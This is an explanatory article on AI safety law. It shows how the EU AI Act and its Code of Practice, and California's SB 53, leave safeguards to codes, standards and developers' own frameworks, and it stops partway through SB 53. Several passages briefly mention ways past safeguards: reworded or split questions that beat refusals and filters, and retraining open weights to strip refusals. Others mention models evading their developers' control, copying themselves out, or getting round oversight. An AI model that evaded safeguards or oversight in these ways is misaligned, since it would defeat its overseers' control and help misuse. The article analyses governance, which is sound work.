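# How AI safety laws leave safeguards to codes, standards and developers' own frameworks

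## Why would an AI safety law leave the safeguards to someone else?

The European Union's AI Act (2024), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (2025) all address the severe risks of the most capable AI models. They require developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures that reduce this risk, such as filtering a model's answers, limiting who may use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. None of the three laws specifies which safeguards are good enough. Developers have to look to a code of practice, technical standards, future regulations or a document of their own. This arrangement, in which a law states a duty and another text or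 body decides what fulfils it, is called delegation. Legislators used it for nuclear plants, factory emissions and data security long before they used it for AI.

Suppose a legislator wants a rule for models that can give expert help with a biological weapon. It is easy to draft a duty not to release such a model without safeguards that stop the misuse, but harder to specify the safeguards. The developer could train the model to refuse, but users find wordings that get past refusals. A second program could screen the answers, but it would have to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, and much of the biology is the same. The developer could admit only vetted customers, which does nothing once someone has stolen the weights. No expert could give the legislator a combination of measures that is known to be sufficient.

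Deciding which models to cover is easier, though it also involves a guess. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier models, meaning general models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate further models. Computing operations are easy to count, but they are a proxy for what a model can do. This is the reason for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a rule or a company's policy calls for further safeguards. One example would be the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon.

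Much of the work of defining such thresholds has fallen to the companies, which do it in developer frameworks. A developer framework, which the two American laws call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's own document on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine state bills, codes and voluntary commitments up to June 2026 and found that every one included a duty or promise to adopt such a document.

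### The readiness problem

Legislating safeguards is difficult partly because of timing. A safeguard has to be specified, working and checkable by the time the capability that calls for it appears, and the difficulty of managing this is called the readiness problem. New capabilities do not appear on a legislative schedule. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that release prompted the White House to consider a government review of the most capable models before deployment, for the first time under the Trump administration. The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme.

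The problem splits into three questions. Is the safeguard written down? Does it work? Can anyone judge that it works?

Writing a safeguard into law means describing it in enough detail for an engineer to build it and an inspector to look for it. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the German law professor Peter Marburger (1981) pointed out that an engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will hold gains little from hearing that it complies with the recognised rules. The engineer needs the thickness, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel. An AI rule that demands "appropriate mitigations" leaves a developer's staff in the same position. They still need to know how many attempts a filter must withstand, by how skilled an attacker, and how many dangerous answers may slip through.

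A filter can meet a detailed specification and still fail, for instance when someone splits one forbidden question into twenty harmless-looking ones. A company may also have a safeguard that works well but that no document describes closely enough for a competitor to copy.

Safeguards are also hard to judge. A boiler inspector can draw on a long record of boiler explosions. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so the evidence for a safeguard against them consists largely of testers' failed attempts to defeat it. The strength of that evidence depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and the access the developer gave them. A regulator without its own specialists may be unable to tell a strong result from a weak one.

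### Why legislators leave the content open

The usual reason is that technology develops faster than legislation, as Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, tells the companies it supervises. Lawmakers in many fields therefore refer to the "state of the art" instead of fixing technical requirements. The legal scholar Sandra Schmitz observes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that a level of technology set in an IT security statute would soon be out of date. An outdated requirement can be worse than none, because a firm that meets it has complied and may see no reason to go further.

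A less flattering explanation is that legislators are avoiding political responsibility. Marburger did not reject open terms altogether, but thought that having so many of them in technical safety law could look like such an evasion. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and vague wording leaves it to officials, judges and engineers who were not elected to make it.

The argument from speed also assumes that somebody outside parliament knows which safeguards to require. In IT security this is often true. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), practitioners who compiled a guideline on the state of the art for Germany's IT security association, listed many known measures, from multi-factor authentication to disk encryption. In the biological weapons case, practitioners may not know yet which safeguards to use. Delegation then keeps the rule up to date, but it also hands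 practitioners a research problem.

### Four ways to delegate

A state-of-the-art clause is the most open form. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for example, a company must take the state of the art into account when it secures personal data. The company first decides what this requires when it chooses its measures, and a regulator or court reviews that choice if a dispute arises. The duty can change without any amendment. Schmitz describes a cycle in which a measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and ends as a generally accepted rule before it falls out of use. A company that keeps the same measures can therefore fall out of compliance. However, a court or authority has to enter into technicians' controversies, which makes judging, the third part of the readiness problem, harder.

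The EU AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their legal duties. Its drafters work after the legislature has finished, in consultation with companies and others, and they can revise the code without reopening the statute. The division of work between industry and the authorities varies. Germany's IT security law lets operators of critical infrastructure propose a security standard for their own sector, which the BSI then approves or rejects. The law took effect in July 2015, and the BSI approved the first such standard, for water and sanitation, in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues note that it remains unclear what criteria the sector used to choose its measures and the BSI used to accept them. Schmitz suspects that industry associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already regard as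 best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

Expert committees at a standards body write a technical standard and decide when to revise it. In the EU, a machinery manufacturer can follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take it to have met the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

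Ernst Benda, then President of Germany's Constitutional Court, gave a constitutional reason for this indirect approach in a lecture published in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). A statute can incorporate one dated edition of a standard, but that edition becomes outdated. If it instead incorporates whatever edition is current, a private association is making law, which was unconstitutional according to the prevailing view in Germany. A rebuttable presumption avoids both problems, because the standard can be updated and a judge can still question it. Benda remained worried about who sits on the standards committees and who supervises them, because their texts largely determine in practice what counts as the state of the art, and may even freeze it.

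The last form is a framework that the regulated firm writes. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow their own accounts of how they handle catastrophic risk. Each developer decides the content and can change it, within whatever procedure the statute lays down. A developer can do this faster than any committee and knows its own models best, but it also bears the burden of strict safeguards. This was the version that proved politically possible in the United States. California's governor vetoed a heavier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and CSIS found that the approaches that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already did.

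The forms also nest. The EU's code of practice, for one, tells developers to write a framework.

### Two readings of "state of the art"

All four forms leave a gap when the drafters, the committee or the firm can find no adequate safeguard. What happens then depends on how one reads the duty, and German nuclear law states the strict reading most clearly.

In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the necessary precautions against damage according to the "state of science and technology". The appeal court thought parliament should have set a more concrete standard for such a dangerous reactor, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional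 Court, which upheld the statute in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges acknowledged that a legislature that uses open terms leaves agencies, and courts if there is a lawsuit, with the difficult task of deciding what they mean. They accepted this because rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back technical development and reduce safety. But they added that the constitution may require the legislature to reconsider its original policy if new developments call it into question.

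The Court distinguished three legal yardsticks. "Generally recognised technical rules" are whatever most practitioners accept, and they lag behind the technology. The "state of the art" is more demanding, since it can include a method that has not yet won general recognition. The "state of science and technology", the yardstick in the Atomic Energy Act, is the strictest and requires whatever precaution the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. Following an earlier judgment of the Federal Administrative Court on the Würgassen nuclear plant, the Court concluded that this yardstick can require a precaution that engineers cannot yet build: "If it is not yet technically feasible, the licence may not be granted" (translated from the passage that Benda and colleagues reproduce).

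Most state-of-the-art clauses are milder. EU law on industrial emissions requires the "best available techniques". A technique counts as "available" if it has been developed on a scale that allows the industry concerned to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. The GDPR lists the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art as a factor to weigh. On this reading, a firm must use the best measures that exist at a bearable cost, and it complies by using them even if they are poor.

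The two readings are easy to confuse in English. *Constitution and Laws*, an overview of nuclear law by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), translates the strict formula as the "state-of-the-art of science and technology". But the readings lead to very different outcomes. Take the model that can help with a biological weapon, and suppose the best filter on the market stops amateurs but not a determined attacker. Under the mild reading, the developer can install the filter and release the model, while the strict reading bars release until someone invents something better.

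Each reading carries a default rule for what the law requires when no adequate safeguard exists. The default at Kalkar was refusal. Marburger derived a similar principle from the German state's constitutional duty to protect life, under which the state may not admit novel technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. The opposite default, that release is lawful, needs no explicit clause. It applies whenever a statute requires only the best available measures and has no rule for cases where they fall short.

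The Court did not require refusal whenever any risk remained. It was enough that science and technology could "practically" rule out the harm, and the public had to bear the remaining uncertainty. Marburger doubted that even this standard could ignore cost entirely, since engineers can always add one more protective layer. He also noted that calculation cannot settle whether danger begins at an accident probability of 10^-5, 10^-6 or 10^-7 per plant and year, because the limit of acceptable risk is a value judgement. The Court did not stop the Kalkar reactor either. The Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nuclear Energy Plan Shelved* reports that Germany gave up the project in 1991, after spending $2.6 billion, because the state government would not issue the operating licence. That refusal came out of years of political conflict, and there is little reason to credit it to the sentence from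 1978.

The strict default was usable in nuclear law because of two conditions that don't automatically hold for AI. First, reactor engineers could often describe the precaution a plant needed even when they could not yet build it, whereas experts may disagree about what precautions would be enough for a model that helps with biological weapons. Second, a nuclear operator had to apply for a licence, which an official could refuse. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the three AI laws requires one before release. A default of refusal therefore has to take another form, such as a statutory ban on releasing a model whose risks are too high, or a promise in the developer's own framework to hold the model back. If there is only a promise, the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

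## What does the EU AI Act require, and what does its Code of Practice add?

The EU AI Act puts duties on developers, which it calls "providers", rather than requiring a licence. Its safety duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, the test for that category under Article 51 is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can also designate a model after an alert from a scientific panel.

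Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, none of which would prevent misuse. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

### Four duties with open wording

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must:

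- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

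Providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but hardly any such protocols exist for biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Act also requires "adequate" cybersecurity, but what counts as adequate depends on who might try to steal the model, since protection that keeps out a lone hacker may do little against a foreign intelligence service.

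The duty to mitigate is the most open of the four. It has no qualifying adjective, and Article 55 does not specify how far a risk has to fall. A provider that has halved a risk has mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the remaining risk is intolerable. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also broad, covering effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

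The article also contains no explicit default rule, such as a ban on releasing a model whose risks the provider cannot reduce enough. A court might still read such a limit into the duty to mitigate. The European Commission notes in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, although it bases its enforcement on them.

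### Standard, code or "alternative adequate means"

A provider can show that it has met these duties in three ways. The safest is to follow a harmonised standard. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, general-purpose models that follow one are presumed to conform, but only to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A standard on protecting weights, for example, would not create a presumption that the provider's defences against misuse are adequate.

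When the duties took effect in August 2025, no such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested one. The difficulty is partly technical. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists obstacles including AI systems' stochastic behaviour (the same input can produce different outputs), their dependence on data, and immature evaluation.

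Until a standard is published, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not describe these means, so the provider has to work out how to show that it complies.

Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a standard. The objectives clause of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also state that codes give no presumption of conformity. In principle, a provider could follow every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55.

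The European Commission promised signatories of the Code less administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. According to GovAI, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories adopt, so a company that rejects the Code will probably still have its safeguards compared with it.

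### What if there had been no code?

Article 56 of the EU AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, and civil society, academics and independent experts may support the process. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including measures for assessing and managing systemic risks.

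The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025 and included a fallback. If the drafters could not finalise a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to set "common rules" through implementing acts. These are binding measures that the Commission adopts after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on them. The drafters missed the May deadline but published the Code on 10 July, and the Commission confirmed it on 1 August, so the Commission did not use this power.

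If the experts had failed to agree on a code, the Commission could have written common rules itself, but it would have faced the same shortage of proven safeguards. This power is also discretionary, since the Commission "may" provide common rules. The power may not have lapsed, because the wording does not clearly tie a finding of inadequacy to the August 2025 date. Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes, so it could arguably impose common rules if the Code became outdated.

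Until July 2026, the EU AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, and its recitals explain that formal approval is unnecessary for an instrument with such limited legal effect. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but the recitals suggest that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough. Common rules are now the only way under Article 56 to impose content like the Code's on a provider that has not signed it.

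### A code that calls for a framework

The Code has three chapters, and the safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and other experts. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety and security chapter when they wrote it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon capture hundreds of models that are no longer among the most advanced, and urged the Commission to update it.

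The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", the Code's version of a developer framework.

The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks. The Code's definition covers methods that somebody has already developed. Despite the similar wording, it is therefore less strict than the yardstick from the Kalkar case, which can also cover precautions that engineers still have to invent.

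According to the first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art". They may use something less advanced if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The detailed measures require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modelling and estimating risks, and testing whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether they are best practice, state of the art or something newer.

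It makes sense to be strict about measurement and flexible about which safeguards are used, because a safeguard's effectiveness matters more than its sophistication. But a great deal then depends on who decides how much safety is enough.

### Tiers and forecasts

Under the second and third commitments, a signatory must identify and analyse the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others. For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate".

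The signatory then defines "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The Code does not prescribe where to set them, but they must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a company might set the first tier at help that a textbook could also give, the second at help that makes a real difference to a biology student, and the third at help that makes a difference to a trained virologist. If its model has reached the second tier, the framework must already include the third.

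For each tier, the framework describes "at a high level" which safeguards the company would need once a model reaches it. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on estimates produced with other providers. The company must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

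These two requirements address the readiness problem more directly than anything in the Act itself. If the company expects to reach the virologist tier in nine to fifteen months, and the safeguard it has listed for that tier is a filter that nobody has managed to build, it has the mismatch in writing while there is still time to act. Without the forecast, the company might not discover the mismatch until the week before launch.

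However, the Code does not require the company to start building the filter by any particular date. A description such as "robust filtering of biological outputs" might pass as high-level, but an engineer would learn very little from it. It is also unclear how closely anyone will examine the forecasts. The AI Office receives the complete framework, but the chairs observed in July 2025 that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a special foresight unit.

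### The decision to proceed

The fourth commitment fills the biggest gap in Article 55. A signatory must describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it may develop, release or use the model only if the risk meets them.

The Code requires the criteria to include a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment (for example, when somebody connects it to new tools), the tests may understate what it can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards. But the margin only has to be "appropriate" to the risk, which is harder for others to check than a fixed margin, such as designing a bridge for twice its expected load.

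If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market, as necessary. Before proceeding, it must add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision. In the example of the filter that stops amateurs but not determined attackers, the company could not release the model just because no better filter existed. It would have to make the risk acceptable some other way, perhaps by serving only vetted laboratories, or wait.

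As written, this is the strict default from Kalkar, with no exception for cost. But the company itself sets the acceptance criteria, judges whether the model meets them, and may revise them later if it records how and why in a changelog.

Two signatories could therefore make opposite decisions about identical models without either breaking its promise not to proceed against its own criteria, because one might accept a chance of catastrophe that the other finds unacceptable. The AI Office can object that a criterion is badly justified, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk.

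### Safeguards against misuse and against theft

The fifth commitment covers safety mitigations, including defences against misuse. Signatories must use measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release the model. The release method matters for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can retrain such a model to remove its refusals. The Code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, none of them compulsory. Some are familiar, such as cleaning the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. The list also includes techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which are closer to a research agenda than to established practice.

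The sixth commitment, on security, is far more specific. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The outside group has major attack infrastructure of its own but no existing access to the company. An appendix lists security objectives and measures for achieving them. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the model weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and review who has access at least every six months. They also run background checks on staff and isolate models in sandboxes so that a model cannot copy itself out. A company may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective.

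An engineer can build from that list, and an inspector can check compliance against it. The drafters could draw on established IT security practice. They had nothing comparable for misuse, so the fifth commitment contains little detail.

Among outside attackers, the compulsory minimum in the security rules covers only non-state groups, so protection against a foreign intelligence service depends on whether the company counts such a service among its "expected threat actors". The whole security commitment also does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. That is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, since a thief would gain little.

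### Must outsiders test the model?

Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify who should carry it out. People disagreed about how far the Code should go in requiring outside evaluators. Developers have reasons to resist outside testing: it takes time, it exposes trade secrets, and few people are qualified to do it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in a reassuring result, and an outside tester can bring expertise that the company lacks, for example in virology.

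With some exceptions, the Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators examine the model, in addition to running their own tests. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Where appropriate, evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every dangerous question. They also need adequate time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

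A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when it has searched early and failed to appoint anyone suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office. This exception is sensible if there are too few evaluators, but the company judges whether a candidate is qualified, and a company that offered unattractive terms might well find nobody.

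The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way it could cause harm. This saves the company from repeating expensive tests for a minor variant. But the reference model need not have had outside evaluation. It can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared, or a later one for which the company looked for outside evaluators but found none. In the second case, the company can also skip outside evaluation for that model's successors, as long as they are no more capable and the company has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

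After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. A company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Testers often find new ways around a safeguard only after working with a model for some time, so these provisions could be as valuable as the tests before launch, although the findings come when the model is already in use.

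### Reports and deadlines

Under the seventh commitment, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. The report includes the test results, the limitations of the safeguards, and at least five examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that officials do not see only favorable ones. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans.

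The Office does not approve the report, however, and companies need not submit it before launch day. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days after launch, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. The tenth commitment requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

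The eighth commitment requires a signatory to make particular people or bodies within the company responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and internally auditing systemic risk. A signatory is presumed to have done this properly if it follows a model structure in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The ninth commitment covers serious incidents and contains some of the firmest rules in the chapter.

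| What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Report a death | 10 days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Update the report on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks |
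| Submit the final incident report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| Give the AI Office a new or updated framework | 5 business days after confirming it internally |
| Update the reports on its most capable models | Every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

The first four deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them. The Code allows delay in exceptional circumstances.

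An official can easily check whether a signatory has met these deadlines, but there is no comparable figure for how many attacks a filter must withstand or what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. The signatory chooses where its risk tiers begin, how much risk it accepts, how large its safety margin is, and nearly all of its safeguards against misuse. Article 56 provides for "key performance indicators as appropriate", and the second draft of the Code included them, but the final chapter has none.

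Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because compliance and safety still depend partly on providers' own criteria. When a provider decides what counts as a conclusive test, or when to stop testing, it takes a position on safety that it does not have to disclose as a decision. This is somewhat overstated for signatories of the Code, who must keep a record of their key decisions and of why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method. The AI Office can ask for that record, but it has to know what to ask for, and the record does not have to be public. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how providers should make them.

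GovAI similarly finds that, for biological risks, the existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate. It adds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public version of a model. Programmes that give trusted users special access have been evaluated less consistently, which matters for staged release because such access may change the risk considerably.

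### Signatories and holdouts

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

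Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The complaint about scope has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers or outside evaluators, or expressly require developers to hold a model back. However, Article 56 expressly provides for a code to supply "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risks, and a duty to mitigate those risks would have little effect if developers could release a model no matter how much risk remained. If Meta offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, it is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

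The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Code is legally voluntary, but the accusation has some basis because companies that refuse to sign can face closer scrutiny and larger fines.

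The chairs had asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Meanwhile, the Commission has been adding guidance on the existing text. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the eighth commitment. The report covers the same three measures as the July 2025 version and contains a detailed checklist for the first, which most needed clarification. Before writing their own frameworks, companies can now consult the report, along with the Act and the Code, on who should be responsible for a dangerous model.

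By then the Commission could also enforce these duties. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

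## What does California's SB 53 make a developer write down?

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own rules for managing catastrophic risk and then follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. California has no counterpart to the EU's Code of Practice. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), Newsom credits the Act with establishing "baseline requirements" for deploying safe AI. The Act specifies what a developer has to write down but not how safe its models have to be.

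### Who has to write, and about which risks

SB 53 says "large frontier developers" must write a framework. According to the text of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When the Act passed, the San Francisco Public Press identified five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Companies below the revenue threshold that train a frontier model have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious incidents.

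For a risk to be catastrophic, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, must be foreseeable from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
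- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the narrower enacted wording, a framework could apparently leave out a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge, even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage.

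### Ten matters and one weak verb

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters.

| Matter | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating standards and best practices | Which ones count, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Defining capability thresholds and assessing models against them | Where the thresholds lie |
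| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Which mitigations, and how well they have to work |
| 4. Reviewing whether mitigations are adequate before release or extensive internal use | What "adequate" means |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to ask, and how much access to give them |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | What triggers an update |
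| 7. Protecting unreleased model weights | Which thieves to plan for |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to look for them, and what to do |
| 9. Internal governance | Who is responsible, and to whom they answer |
| 10. Managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How closely to watch its own models |

A developer must implement and comply with its own framework, and breaking a promise in it is a violation that can bring a civil penalty. But what the developer must do depends on what it wrote, and the Act requires only that it describe an approach. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also note that the law doesn't specify standards or methods but holds a company to the ones it chooses.

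The July draft would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" the mitigations they take and how they assess whether those work. The enacted version lets a developer describe how it makes decisions about mitigations without committing to any particular mitigation.

This was deliberate. In its September analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. In its findings, the Legislature states that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the Act contains no corresponding duty of care.

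### A precise clause and a vague one

Two invented clauses on the third matter, applying mitigations, show how much room this leaves. Suppose two developers each have a model that may help with biological weapons. The first developer's framework contains this clause:

> Before we release a model that has reached our biological threshold, two outside teams will each spend 200 hours trying to get past its filter. If either team obtains a usable answer to more than one of our 50 test questions, we will not release the model.

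The second developer writes:

> If our assessments show a potential for catastrophic risk, we will decide case by case which mitigations are appropriate.

The first clause clearly satisfies the wording of SB 53. It describes a mitigation, ties it to an assessment, and covers part of the fourth and fifth matters. Anyone with the test records could check whether the developer had followed it.

It is debatable whether the second clause is enough. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a promise to decide later hardly fits that definition. The Act also penalises a failure to publish a "compliant document", which implies that some documents fall short, and courts must interpret the Act liberally in light of its purposes. On the other hand, deciding case by case is an approach, and the clause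 describes it. The developer could probably make the clause compliant by adding a procedure in which a named committee reviews the test results, chooses the mitigations and records its reasons. That would be an organisational protocol, but it still would not commit the company to any particular safeguard.

A precise clause can also be lax. If the first developer changed "more than one" to "more than 40", its clause would be just as easy to check but would allow release with a filter that failed on most of the questions. Section 22757.12 does not distinguish between the two versions.

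The advocacy group ARI made a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the Act requires no "level of sufficiency", and that a company could write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. ARI is right that the Act sets no such level, but its example is slightly overstated. A document with no protocols for mitigating risk would not meet the Act's definition of a framework, although a company could come close to what ARI describes.

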